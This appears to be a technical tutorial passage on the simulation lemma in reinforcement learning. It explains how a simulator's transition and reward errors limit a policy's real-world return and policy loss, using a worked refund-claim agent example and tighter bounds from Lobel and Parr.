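# How simulator error limits real-world return: the simulation lemma, compounding error and objective mismatch

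## Simulators, returns and policy loss

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error to take actions that earn reward. Trials on a physical robot or a live website are slow and expensive, and some mistakes are permanent. Developers therefore often let the agent practise in a simulator, which is any substitute for the real environment that takes the agent's action and produces what comes next. Engineers write some simulators by hand, from the laws of physics or the rules of a game. Other simulators, usually called world models, are neural networks that learn to predict the real environment from records of it.

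Practice in the simulator produces a policy, a rule for choosing actions, which the developer then deploys in the real environment. Only the reward it earns there counts. The simulator will be wrong in places, so a policy that did well in it may do worse in the real environment. The simulation lemma, the basic theorem on this gap, limits the difference between a policy's simulated and real reward to a quantity that grows with the simulator's error per step and with the length of the task. Kearns and Singh (2002) proved it as one step in a larger argument in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*.

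### A task of fifty steps

Suppose a company wants an agent to settle refund claims in its customer system. Each claim takes 50 steps. At each step, the agent reads the screen and takes one action, such as opening an order, filling in a field or pressing a button. The company has logs of its clerks doing this work, with auditors' scores for each step, and it trains a language model on them as the simulator. Given the claim so far and the agent's latest action, the model generates the next screen and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent trains only in this simulator. It is then deployed on the live system, where auditors set the reward for each step.

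The standard mathematical description of such a task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of each next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a discount factor γ that sets the weight of later rewards. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A single screenshot seldom meets this condition, since whether a button works may depend on a form from ten steps earlier. The state has to contain everything from the past that still affects what happens next, which for the refund agent means the full transcript of the claim. Even the transcript may not be enough if the live system has hidden information, such as a fraud flag. Kearns and Singh note as a caveat that their results assume the agent can observe the state.

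The live system and the language model are then two Markov decision processes with the same states and actions but different P and R. A policy π(a | s) gives the probability of each action in each state, and it can run in either process. One run on one claim produces a return, which is the sum of the rewards, here between 0 and 50. Returns vary from run to run because both the environment and the policy may involve chance. The value of a policy is its expected return from a given starting state. The refund policy therefore has a simulated value, which the company can compute as often as it likes, and a real value, which the company wants to know.

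Many theorems concern tasks without a fixed end, where a plain sum of rewards could grow forever. Theorists then multiply a reward t steps ahead by γ^t, with γ below 1, and define the value as

V^π(s) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + γ R(s₁, a₁) + γ² R(s₂, a₂) + … | s₀ = s ].

With rewards of at most 1, this cannot exceed 1/(1−γ), the effective horizon. At γ = 0.98 the effective horizon is 50, the same as in the refund task, where it is just the number of steps, H = 50, because the task ends. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, recall that the discount can be read as a probability of 1−γ that the task stops after each step. At γ = 0.98, the task then lasts 50 steps on average.

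Rewards beyond the effective horizon still contribute to a policy's value. With γ = 0.98, a reward 50 steps ahead has a weight of 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. Kearns and Singh calculated how many steps are enough to capture a policy's value to within a chosen tolerance. For γ = 0.98 and a tolerance of one unit of reward, their formula gives about 196 steps, nearly four effective horizons.

### Transition error and reward error

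Measuring a simulator's error requires a distance between the outcome probabilities it predicts and the real ones. Suppose the refund agent presses "Submit" in some state. The live system shows a confirmation page with probability 0.90, shows an error message with probability 0.08 and times out with probability 0.02. The simulator gives these outcomes probabilities of 0.95, 0.05 and 0.

| Next screen | Live system | Simulator | Difference | Smaller of the two |
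|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| Error message | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Time-out | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 | 0 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.95 |

The sum of the differences, 0.10, is the L1 distance between the two distributions. The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any single event. Here it is 0.05, because the simulator overstates the probability of a confirmation page by 0.05 and no other event has a larger error. Total variation is always half of L1, because any excess probability the simulator gives to some outcomes is matched by an equal shortfall on others, and L1 counts both.

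The last column gives the same number by a different method, which Lobel and Parr use. Adding up the smaller probability for each outcome gives the overlap of the two distributions, 0.95, and total variation is 1 minus this overlap, or 0.05. One can therefore pair draws from the simulator with draws from the live system so that they agree with probability 0.95, and no pairing agrees more often.

The factor of two between L1 distance and total variation distance often causes confusion. Lobel and Parr state their bounds in L1 distance, as does *A Survey on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2022), so an error of 0.10 in their formulas is a total variation distance of 0.05.

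The transition error, ε_P, is the total variation distance between the simulator's and the real next-state distributions, at the state and action where that distance is largest. If "Submit" is the refund simulator's worst case, then ε_P = 0.05. Because ε_P is a maximum, one rare screen that the language model predicts very badly pushes it close to 1, even if the model is accurate everywhere else. Luo and colleagues point out that a low worst-case error is hard to achieve or even to assess in practice.

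Another drawback of total variation is that it ignores how similar two outcomes are. A simulator that always places a robot's hand one millimetre from its true position has a total variation distance of 1, the same as a simulator that places it several metres away. For such cases, some theorists prefer the Wasserstein distance, which also reflects how far apart the outcomes are. The refund simulator has a milder form of this problem. If it gets a timestamp on the page wrong, it has, strictly speaking, produced a different state, so what counts as error depends partly on what the state is defined to include.

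The reward error, ε_R, is the largest difference between the simulated and the real expected reward for any state and action. If the auditors would give a certain step 0.6 on average and the simulator gives it 0.7, then ε_R is at least 0.1. Much of the older work could omit ε_R because, as Luo and colleagues note, designers often have an explicit reward function, such as a game's score, and need to learn only the transitions. The refund company has no such formula, and the same network generates both its screens and its rewards. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) warns that learned rewards for robots need independent validation.

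### Scoring a policy and choosing one

A company can use a simulator to score a policy it already has, or to search among many policies for the one with the highest score, as training does. A simulator may be bad at scoring a given policy but good for finding the best one, or the other way round, so each use needs its own measure of failure.

Evaluation error measures how accurately the simulator scores a policy. It is the difference between the policy's value in the simulator and its value in the real environment. Policy loss measures how much real value the company loses by choosing its policy in the simulator. It is the real value of the best policy minus the real value of the chosen one. The company can estimate the evaluation error of its refund policy by running it on live claims for a while and comparing its average return with the average in the simulator. It can seldom estimate policy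 loss this way, because nobody knows which policy is best in the real environment.

Suppose for the moment that there are only two policies to choose from, A and B, and two candidate simulators.

| | Value of A | Value of B | Policy that looks best | Policy loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live system | 40 | 36 | A | 0 |
| First simulator | 30 | 26 | A | 0 |
| Second simulator | 37 | 38 | B | 4 |

The first simulator scores both policies 10 points too low, a fifth of the whole scale, so its figures are very poor forecasts of real performance. But it ranks the policies correctly, so training on it loses no real return. The second simulator has smaller errors, but it scores A 3 points too low and B 2 points too high, which reverses their order. The company therefore deploys B and gets 4 points less on every claim than it would have with A.

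Evaluation error still limits policy loss. Lobel and Parr show that the loss is at most the evaluation error of the policy that is best in reality plus that of the policy that is best in the simulator. For the second simulator, this bound is 3 + 2 = 5 points, and the company actually loses 4. For the first, the bound is 20 points, but the loss is zero. Accurate scores for these two policies are therefore sufficient for a good choice but not necessary.

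Nobody can identify both policies beforehand, because the best real policy is unknown and which policy looks best depends on the simulator's errors. Theorists therefore bound the evaluation error of every policy at once and double that bound. The lecture notes *Approximate Planning* state the result in this form and add a term for imperfect training, since the search may stop before it finds the simulator's best policy. If that policy scores 38 in the simulator and training ends with one that scores 37.5, the upper bound on the policy loss rises by 0.5.

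### Where the simulation lemma came from

Kearns and Singh (2002), the journal version of a conference paper with the same title (Kearns and Singh, 1998), was about exploration, not deployment from a simulator. An agent in an unknown environment must divide its time between actions that already seem good and actions whose effects it doesn't yet know. Earlier guarantees for general Markov decision processes held only in the limit of infinite experience. Kearns and Singh wanted an algorithm that comes close to the best possible return after a number of steps that is polynomial in the number of states, the horizon and the desired accuracy, meaning that the number grows like some fixed power of these quantities.

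Their algorithm, E³ (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), builds a simulator as it goes. It counts what happens after each action in each state, and once it has tried every action in a state often enough, it labels that state "known". It uses the counts to build a model of the known states, and represents all other states as a single state with no reward and no exit. It then computes two plans in this model, one that maximizes return and one that maximizes the chance of reaching an unknown state. Kearns and Singh proved that the first plan comes close to the best return available in the real environment, or the second has a good chance of reaching an unknown state, or both. Because the number of states is finite, the learning must eventually end.

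All of this depends on the model's returns being close to the real ones, which the simulation lemma guarantees. Kearns and Singh used the lemma to work back from the accuracy they wanted in the return to the accuracy needed in the estimated probabilities. From that they derived how many visits a state needs before it can count as known.

The original simulation lemma measures the model's error entry by entry: each transition probability must lie within a small tolerance of the real one. This is a weak condition when there are many states. If the real environment leads to any of a million screens with equal probability, and the simulator spreads its probability evenly over half of them, no entry is off by more than one in a million, yet the total variation distance is 0.5. To rule out such cases, the lemma requires a tolerance that shrinks in proportion to the inverse square of the number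 of states, and the number of visits E³ needs before a state counts as known grows with the fourth power of the number of states.

In *Exploration in Metric State Spaces*, Kakade, Kearns and Langford (2003) wanted to treat very large or continuous state spaces, such as a maze in which a robot can predict the effect of its movements anywhere within its line of sight. The old condition is useless with infinitely many states, so they restated the lemma using the L1 distance between whole next-state distributions, which removed the number of states from the bound. Recent authors usually mean this later form. Luo and colleagues and Lobel and Parr both credit the lemma to Kearns and Singh but state it with the L1 distance.

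E³ built its model from its own visits to the real environment, and its designers could use the count of those visits to judge how far to trust the model. Many simulators from 2025 and 2026 provide no such count. In *Qwen-AgentWorld*, for example, the Qwen Team (2026) trains agents against a language model that predicts the responses of terminals, websites and phones. In other systems, the simulator also generates the reward. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) use a language model for this in *Scaling Agent Learning via Experience Synthesis*, while World-VLA-Loop, a robotics system described in the survey *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026), uses a video model. An agent trained this way can complete a long training run on rewards that did not come from a real environment, and both ε_P and ε_R then contribute to the gap between its score in the simulator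 and its real return.

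## The simulation lemma and its proof

The simulation lemma turns ε_R and ε_P into a limit on how far a simulator can misjudge a policy. Take any policy π. Write V^π(s) for its value in the real environment from starting state s, and V̂^π(s) for its value in the simulator. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, then for every s

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ ε_R/(1−γ) + γε_P/(1−γ)².

The left side is the evaluation error. On the right, the effective horizon multiplies the reward error, and roughly the square of the effective horizon multiplies the transition error. Lobel and Parr write the transition term as γε_T/(2(1−γ)²), where ε_T is the L1 distance. Since ε_T = 2ε_P, the two formulas agree.

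For a task of H steps without discounting, their version becomes Hε_R + H(H−1)ε_P/2 after the same conversion. In the refund task, where H = 50, this multiplies the reward error by 50 and the transition error by 1,225. If the 0.05 error on "Submit" is the simulator's worst, the transition term alone is about 61 points, although no policy can score more than 50 in this task.

### The proof

The proof starts from the Bellman equation, which splits a policy's value into the reward for the present step and the discounted value of the next state. Write R^π(s) for the expected reward when π picks the action in state s, and P^πV for the expected value of V at the next state. The real environment and the simulator each have their own equation:

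V^π = R^π + γP^πV^π

V̂^π = R̂^π + γP̂^πV̂^π

Subtracting one from the other leaves the term P^πV^π − P̂^πV̂^π, which is awkward because both the probabilities and the values differ. The trick is to add and subtract P̂^πV^π, the real values averaged with the simulator's probabilities:

V^π − V̂^π = (R^π − R̂^π) + γ(P^π − P̂^π)V^π + γP̂^π(V^π − V̂^π).

Each piece now contains only one kind of difference. The reward difference R^π − R̂^π is at most ε_R in size. The piece γP̂^π(V^π − V̂^π) is γ times the evaluation error averaged over the simulator's next states. An average cannot exceed the maximum, so this piece is at most γD, where D is the largest evaluation error over all states.

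That leaves (P^π − P̂^π)V^π, the change in the expected value of the next state when the simulator's probabilities replace the real ones. Multiplying the L1 distance, 2ε_P, by the largest possible value, 1/(1−γ), gives a bound twice as large as necessary. Both sets of probabilities sum to 1, so subtracting the same constant from every value does not change the difference between the two expected values. Values lie between 0 and 1/(1−γ), so subtracting the midpoint, 1/(2(1−γ)), leaves every value within 1/(2(1−γ)) of zero, and the bound falls to ε_P/(1−γ). *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) omits this step, known as centring, and ends with a constant twice as large.

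Together, the three estimates give

D ≤ ε_R + γε_P/(1−γ) + γD.

Moving γD to the left and dividing by 1−γ gives the lemma. Lobel and Parr, who take this proof from lecture notes by Jiang (2018), point out that the recursion counts the transition error again at every step, as if the simulator could misplace new probability forever. They also prove a tighter bound that avoids this.

### Reward errors and transition errors

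At γ = 0.99, the effective horizon is 100 steps and the maximum value is 100. A reward error of 0.01 then adds at most 0.01/0.01 = 1 to the evaluation error, while a transition error of the same size can add as much as 0.99 × 0.01/0.0001 = 99, which is nearly the maximum value.

A transition error can do more harm than a reward error because it also affects later steps. If the simulator gives a step 0.61 where the auditors would give 0.60, the run continues from the right state and the error stays at 0.01. The same error on every step adds up to 1 point. But if the simulator shows a confirmation page where the live system would have timed out, the rest of the run takes place in the wrong state, and every later reward may be wrong.

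*Memphis* (Ahmed and Khalil, 2026) describes an evaluation in which an AI agent manages two workers in Cairo who buy parts and assemble desk lamps. A language model simulates the workers, the shops and the city, and the agent's score is the number of lamps delivered on time. In one early trial, the simulator treated the delivery address as impossible to find offline, so none of the 14 completed lamps arrived. In a different run, the workers had no difficulty with the same address. One wrong transition near the end meant that none of the earlier work counted toward the score. By comparison, if a reward model had overvalued each lamp by 1%, the error for the same delivery would have been 0.14 of a lamp.

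A bound of 99 on a scale of 100 means that almost any evaluation error is possible if all we know is that the transition error is 0.01. The simulator may still be good, because the actual error depends on where its transitions are wrong and how much the predicted and true outcomes differ in value.

### The identity behind the bound

Before any step of the proof replaces a quantity by its maximum, the two values satisfy an exact equation:

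V^π − V̂^π = g + γP̂^π(V^π − V̂^π), where g = (R^π − R̂^π) + γ(P^π − P̂^π)V^π.

Here g is the error that a single step contributes. The difference V^π − V̂^π appears on both sides, so one can substitute the whole equation into its own last term, again and again. Each substitution moves the simulator one step forward and adds another discounted copy of g. The result is a sum over the states that the policy visits in the simulator:

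V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀) = Σ_t γ^t E_sim[ R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s_t, a_t) − P̂(s′ | s_t, a_t)) V^π(s′) ].

The lecture notes *Certainty Equivalence* derive it this way. Jamieson's *Sample Complexity with a Generative Model* gets the same result for known rewards in a few lines of matrix algebra. This form combines real values with simulated occupancy, the discounted distribution of states and actions that a policy visits in the simulator.

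Had the proof added and subtracted P^πV̂^π instead, the roles would have been reversed:

V^π(s₀) − V̂^π(s₀) = Σ_t γ^t E_real[ R(s_t, a_t) − R̂(s_t, a_t) + γ Σ_s′ (P(s′ | s_t, a_t) − P̂(s′ | s_t, a_t)) V̂^π(s′) ].

*World Models Need Not Be Right to Rank Policies Right* (Ariq and Ahmad, 2026) uses this form, which combines real occupancy with simulated values. The two sums are equal.

Each form of the lemma pairs visits from one environment with values from the other. To see why, imagine a run that spends its first t steps in the live system and the rest in the simulator. Its expected return is the simulated value at t = 0 and approaches the real value as t grows. Raising t by one moves a single step from the simulator to the live system. The steps before it are real, so this form uses real occupancy, and the steps after it are simulated, so it uses simulated values. Adding up the changes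 gives the whole evaluation error. Starting in the simulator and finishing in the live system gives the other form.

The "Submit" button illustrates the effect of weighting by values. Suppose the refund agent presses it once per claim, after ten steps, with at most 40 points left to earn. Suppose also that the simulator is accurate in every other respect, and that the agent then earns an average of 36 points after a confirmation page, 30 after an error message and 10 after a time-out.

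| Next screen | Live probability | Simulated probability | Points still to come | Contribution to the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmation | 0.90 | 0.95 | 36 | +1.8 |
| Error message | 0.08 | 0.05 | 30 | −0.9 |
| Time-out | 0.02 | 0 | 10 | −0.2 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | | +0.7 |

The simulator overstates the agent's value by 0.7 points. The proof uses only the fact that the remaining value lies between 0 and 40, so it bounds the error at 0.05 × 40 = 2 points. If the agent recovered equally well from all three screens, the error would be zero, although the total variation distance would still be 0.05.

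The lemma follows from the identity by replacing every bracket with its worst case, ε_R + γε_P/(1−γ), and summing the discounts to 1/(1−γ). *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) proves the transition part of the lemma this way. The lemma is therefore pessimistic, because it assumes that the policy always visits the state with the largest error and that the error there always moves probability from the best possible future to the worst.

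A company with records of its policy in the live system could use the real-occupancy form to find which steps cause the error. For each real action, it would compare the simulated value of the screen that actually followed with the average simulated value of the screens the simulator would have generated. The company can find the total error without the form, because the records already contain the real returns.

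### From evaluation error to policy loss

The lemma concerns one policy in two environments. Policy loss concerns two policies in one environment: π*, which is best in reality, and π̂, which is best in the simulator. Lobel and Parr connect the two by adding and subtracting both policies' simulated values:

V^π* − V^π̂ = (V^π* − V̂^π*) + (V̂^π* − V̂^π̂) + (V̂^π̂ − V^π̂).

The brackets at either end are evaluation errors, one for each policy. The bracket in the middle cannot be positive, because π̂ has the highest value in the simulator. This proves the earlier bound on policy loss, the sum of the two evaluation errors, and the lemma limits each of them:

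V^π* − V^π̂ ≤ 2ε_R/(1−γ) + 2γε_P/(1−γ)².

For the second simulator in the earlier example, which wrongly ranked policy B above policy A, the three brackets are 40 − 37 = 3, 37 − 38 = −1 and 38 − 36 = 2, and they add up to the actual loss of 4. The bound is 5 because it omits the −1. The loss would equal the bound only if the simulator underestimated the best policy's return, overestimated the chosen policy's return and predicted nearly equal returns for the two.

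At γ = 0.99, the doubled bound works out as follows.

| Error in the simulator | Evaluation error at most | Policy loss at most |
|---|---|---|
| Reward error 0.01 | 1 | 2 |
| Reward error 0.025 | 2.5 | 5 |
| Transition error 0.01 | 99 | 198 |
| Transition error 0.001 | 9.9 | 19.8 |
| Transition error 1/3,960 | 2.5 | 5 |

At a transition error of 0.01, the bound allows a policy loss of 198 on a scale of 100, so it guarantees nothing. For the bound to guarantee a loss of at most 5 points, the simulator's next-state probabilities must be within about 1 in 4,000 of the real ones at every state and action, and the rewards must be exact. If the transitions were exact instead, a reward error of 0.025 would give the same guarantee. A designer who relies on the lemma should therefore worry about the transitions first.

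The lecture notes *Model approximation* (2024) credit the bound on policy loss to Müller (1997), a year before the Kearns and Singh conference paper usually cited for the lemma. The notes also give a version of the bound that can be much smaller. It replaces 1/(1−γ), the largest possible range of values, with the actual range of the optimal values in the simulator, which the designer can compute. If the best policy in the simulator scores between 85 and 95 from every state, because it can recover from almost anything, the range is 10 instead of 100, and the bound on policy loss for a transition error of 0.01 falls from 198 to 19.8. Tasks with irreversible mistakes don't benefit, since some of their states are worth far less than others.

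### When a choice between candidates is certain to be right

Developers often choose among a few policies, such as saved versions from one training run, rather than search over all possible ones. Suppose the simulator scores each candidate to within e points of its real value. If the best candidate leads the others by more than 2e in real value, it also comes first in the simulator, because its score is at most e too low and any rival's is at most e too high. Lee, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Predict the Reward, Not the World*, prove this for agents that write several machine-learning programs and must choose one to run. When the lead is 2e or less, the simulator may rank another candidate first, but that candidate's real value is at most 2e below the best.

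The developer sees only the simulated scores, but the argument also works in reverse. A candidate that leads its rivals by more than 2e in the simulator is also better than them in the real environment. With a transition error of 1 in 3,960 and exact rewards at γ = 0.99, e is 2.5, so a simulated lead of more than 5 points is enough to show that the candidate is better.

This condition helps little during training. A training run moves through policies that differ by tiny amounts, and the simulator's best policy usually has neighbours that score almost as well. The gap between their scores is then too small to rely on, and only the limit of 2e on the loss still applies.

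The condition is also not necessary for a correct choice. The first of the earlier simulators had an e of 10 but still correctly ranked two policies only 4 points apart, because its evaluation errors for the two were equal. Ariq and Ahmad make this precise by writing out the identity for each policy and subtracting one from the other. The error in the simulated lead is the difference between the two evaluation errors, so any error they share cancels.

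They measured how much of the error cancels in two locomotion tasks from a physics benchmark, using 45 policies for each task. The benchmark served as the real environment, and the simulator was learned from data. For policies from the same training run, the error in one policy's lead over another was 67% of the sum of their separate errors in one task and 11% in the other. So cancellation can be large, but a designer can't assume it. In the task with less cancellation, errors cancelled no more for policies from the same run than for unrelated ones.

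### The assumptions

The lemma compares two processes with the same states and actions, so that one policy can run in both. The refund simulator nominally meets this condition because it reads and writes the same kind of text as the live system. Many learned simulators instead predict a compact internal vector, the latent state. Ariq and Ahmad note that the analysis also applies to these simulators if the policy, the reward predictor and the transition model together make the vector a Markov state. A vector that omits a detail on which later rewards depend isn't a Markov state.

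Comparing average scores also requires that both environments start from the same mix of states. If the simulator is trained on last year's claims and this year's are harder, the averages differ even when every transition is exact. At γ = 0.99, a total variation distance of 0.05 between the two mixes can add another 5 points to the evaluation error.

Bounded rewards matter because the transition term scales with the range of the rewards. *Soft Deterministic Policy Gradient with Gaussian Smoothing* (2026) states the lemma for any maximum reward, which multiplies only the transition term. Suppose the auditors subtract 100 points whenever the agent pays the wrong person. Rewards now range from −100 to 1, and the transition term becomes 101 times larger. A transition error of 1 in 3,960, which used to allow an evaluation error of 2.5 points, now allows more than 250. The lemma is therefore weakest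 for tasks with rare but severe mistakes, where a designer would most like a guarantee. If rewards are unbounded, the lemma gives no finite bound, and one needs other methods, such as those of Bozkurt and colleagues (2023), which *Model approximation* cites for unbounded costs.

The most demanding assumption is that ε_P covers every state and action. A single rare screen that the language model gets entirely wrong raises the bound at γ = 0.99 to 9,900. The identity shows that this screen adds no error if the policy never reaches it. *Off-policy evaluation for MDPs with unknown structure* (2015) proves a version that needs an accurate model only for the policy under evaluation, and other versions average the error over the states a policy visits. These versions are enough for scoring a known policy but are harder to use in training, where nobody knows beforehand which policy the search will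 produce.

Jamieson calculates how much data is needed for a model to be accurate everywhere. He assumes the most favourable conditions, in which the learner can try any action in any state of the real environment any number of times. Learning every next-state distribution well enough to evaluate all policies at once takes a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of states. But a designer usually wants only one good policy, and finding one requires only the average of a single fixed function, the optimal value, over the next states of each action, rather than the whole distributions. The number of samples needed for that grows only in proportion to the number of states, so with 1,000 states it is smaller by roughly a factor of 1,000.

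Total variation penalizes small displacements too heavily for physical systems. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) proves a version of the lemma for deterministic dynamics that instead uses the distance between the predicted and real states. This version assumes limits on how quickly the rewards, the policy's actions and the next state can change as the state changes. At γ = 0.99, the bound applies only if those limits prevent a small displacement from growing by more than about 1% per step. An object that tips over or slips out of a gripper can easily break that condition.

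Finally, the Bellman equation requires the Markov property. Ahmed and Khalil need no assumption about the screen or the scene because they take the entire history h_t (every message, action, payment and delivery so far) as the state. The Markov property then holds even with the refund system's hidden fraud flag, because the real next-step probabilities given a history average over whether the flag is set.

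Their proof does not use the Bellman equation either. It runs the real environment and the simulator side by side from the same start. While the two histories agree, the policy sees the same thing in both and takes the same action. One can then pair the two next histories so that they differ with probability exactly ε(h_t, a_t), the total variation distance at that step. Once they differ, the final scores can be anywhere up to R_max apart, where R_max is the highest possible score. The evaluation error is therefore at most R_max times the probability that the histories ever separate, which gives

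|J(π) − Ĵ(π)| ≤ R_max · Σ_t E_real[ε(h_t, a_t)],

where J and Ĵ are the expected scores in the real environment and in the simulator, and the sum runs over the H steps of the task.

Using full histories as states restores the Markov property but makes the simulator's error very hard to measure. E³ could count its visits to a state because states recurred, but a long history almost never recurs, so each one has at most one real outcome to compare with the simulator's predicted distribution. Ahmed and Khalil do not estimate the one-step errors of their simulated city, and they state that their bound gives no numerical guarantee on any agent's score.

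## How the bound depends on the horizon, and how tight it is

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, every policy's expected discounted return lies between 0 and 100, so no evaluation error can exceed 100. But the simulation lemma's bound is 990 when the transition error ε_P is 0.1. Lobel and Parr derived a replacement that is the tightest bound possible given only ε_P and the reward error ε_R.

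### Misplaced probability

If we ignore reward errors, we can derive the lemma's transition term by assuming that after t steps the simulator's state distribution is at most tε_P away from the real one in total variation. The expected rewards at that step then differ by at most tε_P, and summing γ^t · tε_P over all steps gives exactly γε_P/(1−γ)². With ε_P = 0.01, this bound on the distance reaches 1 after 100 steps and 2 after 200, although a total variation distance cannot exceed 1.

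The estimate adds 1% of the total probability at every step, even though a simulated run and the matching real run can separate only once.

Lobel and Parr therefore track the overlap of the two state distributions. Both processes start in the same state, so the overlap begins at 1. Suppose the overlap is m after t steps. From each state where the processes share probability, their next-state distributions overlap by at least 1−ε_P, so at least m(1−ε_P) is still shared one step later. Probability outside the overlap can only add to this. After t steps the overlap is therefore at least (1−ε_P)^t, and the total variation distance is at most 1 − (1−ε_P)^t.

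| Steps taken | Usual estimate of the distance, ε_P = 0.01 | Limit from the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.096 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.634 |
| 200 | 2.00 | 0.866 |
| 500 | 5.00 | 0.993 |

Capping the usual estimate at 1 tightens the bound, but not as much as using the overlap. At γ = 0.99 and ε_P = 0.01, the lemma bounds the evaluation error by 99, the capped estimate by 62.8, and the overlap by 49.7.

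The overlap counts a slightly wrong state as completely wrong, so it cannot measure how a small state error grows when the simulator's output becomes its next input.

### The tight bound and an example that reaches it

To bring rewards back in, suppose that the policy's real value is the higher of the two. (The argument for the opposite case is the same with the roles exchanged.) At step t, let m_t be the overlap. On the shared part, the real and simulated rewards differ by at most ε_R. On the rest, which has probability 1−m_t in each process, the worst case is a real reward of 1 and a simulated reward of 0. The expected rewards at step t therefore differ by at most

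(1−m_t) + m_tε_R = 1 − (1−ε_R)m_t ≤ 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_P)^t.

Multiplying by γ^t and adding up over all steps gives Lobel and Parr's bound:

|V^π(s) − V̂^π(s)| ≤ 1/(1−γ) − (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P)).

With exact rewards, the right side equals γε_P/((1−γ)(1−γ+γε_P)). This differs from the lemma's bound only in the denominator, where 1−γ+γε_P replaces one of the two factors of 1−γ. The difference is minor while ε_P is much smaller than 1−γ, but once ε_P is much larger, this bound levels off just below the maximum value.

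| Transition error at γ = 0.99 | Simulation lemma | Tight bound | Tight bound doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 1.96 |
| 0.001 | 9.9 | 9.0 | 18.0 |
| 0.01 | 99 | 49.7 | 99.5 |
| 0.05 | 495 | 83.2 | 166 |
| 0.1 | 990 | 90.8 | 182 |

Lobel and Parr also show that the lemma is the best bound of its kind for small errors, because it is the straight line that touches the tight bound at zero error. A strong guarantee requires small errors, so the new formula barely helps a designer who wants one. With exact rewards, for example, the transition error that guarantees a policy loss of at most 5 points rises only from 1 in 3,960 to 1 in 3,861.

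To prove that no smaller bound is possible, Lobel and Parr construct an example with two states. In the real environment, state 1 gives a reward of 1 per step, state 2 gives 0, and the process never leaves its starting state. In the simulator, state 1 gives a reward of 1−ε_R and leads to state 2 with probability ε_P at each step. Starting from state 1, the real value is 1/(1−γ) and the simulated value is (1−ε_R)/(1−γ(1−ε_P)), which differ by exactly the bound.

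The false exit acts like a lower discount factor. A discount factor of 0.99 is equivalent to a 0.01 probability that the task ends at each step. Adding a 1% chance of moving to state 2 raises the per-step probability that the rewards stop to 0.0199, so the effective horizon in the simulator drops from 100 steps to about 50.

The reverse case is the worrying one for a designer. Suppose the live refund system has a 0.01 probability of permanently locking the agent out at each step, and the simulator never locks it out. If the agent earns 1 point per step while it has access, its score is 100 in the simulator but about 50 in the real environment, even though the simulator's prediction at each step is correct 99 times out of 100.

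*Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* cites Lobel and Parr as evidence that better guarantees must come from the learning objective rather than from a tighter analysis. That is true if we know only ε_R and ε_P, but we can prove a smaller bound for the same ε_P if we also know that the agent can recover from a wrong step or rarely encounters one.

### Policy loss

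Lobel and Parr prove tightness only for evaluation error. To bound policy loss, they double the bound, as with the original lemma, and the doubled bound can again exceed the maximum value. At γ = 0.99, it does so once ε_P passes about 0.0101.

For small errors, however, the doubling can actually occur. Suppose an agent chooses between two actions in its starting state, at γ = 0.99. Action A gives 1 point and action B gives 0.902. In the real environment, A always leads back to the start, while B has a 0.1% chance of a permanent breakdown, after which the agent earns nothing. The simulator wrongly assigns the 0.1% chance of breakdown to A. It also replaces B's breakdown with an equally unlikely move to a state that gives 1 point per step forever. The transition error is 0.001 for both actions.

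| | Real value | Simulated value |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 100 | 91.0 |
| Always B | 82.1 | 91.1 |

B scores 0.1 points higher in the simulator, but choosing it loses 17.9 points in the real environment. The doubled bound for this transition error is 18.0, so a designer who knows only the worst-case transition error cannot expect a better proof to remove the factor of two.

### Tasks with a fixed number of steps

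The same argument works for a task of H steps without discounting. Adding up 1 − (1−ε_R)(1−ε_P)^t over the H steps gives

|V^π − V̂^π| ≤ H − (1−ε_R) · (1 − (1−ε_P)^H)/ε_P.

For the refund task with H = 50, ε_P = 0.01 and exact rewards, this bound is 10.5 points out of 50, while the standard formula H(H−1)ε_P/2 gives 12.25. With ε_P = 0.05, the error on the "Submit" button in the earlier example, the bound is 31.5 points, while the standard formula gives about 61, more than the 50 points possible.

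The subtracted term, (1 − (1−ε_P)^H)/ε_P, is at most 1/ε_P, so with a transition error of 0.01 the bound can rule out error in at most 100 steps' worth of reward, however long the task is. The bound grows roughly with the square of H for short tasks, because every extra step adds reward that an earlier mistake can spoil, and by almost one point per step for very long tasks. At H = 500 and ε_P = 0.01, it allows an error of about 401 points out of 500.

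Many agents receive only one reward, at the end, for success or failure. Suppose the auditors check the claim only after the 50th action and award 1 if it was settled correctly and 0 otherwise. Only the overlap after the last action matters, so the evaluation error is at most 1 − 0.99^50, or about 0.40. Lee and colleagues prove a simpler version for machine-learning programs, where the steps are the stages of execution (preprocessing, training epochs and evaluation). Their limit is Hε_P, capped at 1, plus the error of the model that scores the predicted result. With 50 steps and an exact scorer, this limit is 0.50.

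With a single reward at the end, the error therefore grows at most in proportion to H, not to its square. As a share of the highest possible return, however, the guarantee is weaker than when reward arrives throughout the task. An error of 0.40 out of 1 is 40%, while 10.5 out of 50 is 21%. The share is larger with a single final reward because the whole return depends on the point where the simulated and real runs are furthest apart, whereas an agent rewarded throughout earns much of its return before the runs have had time to separate.

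### Linear or quadratic

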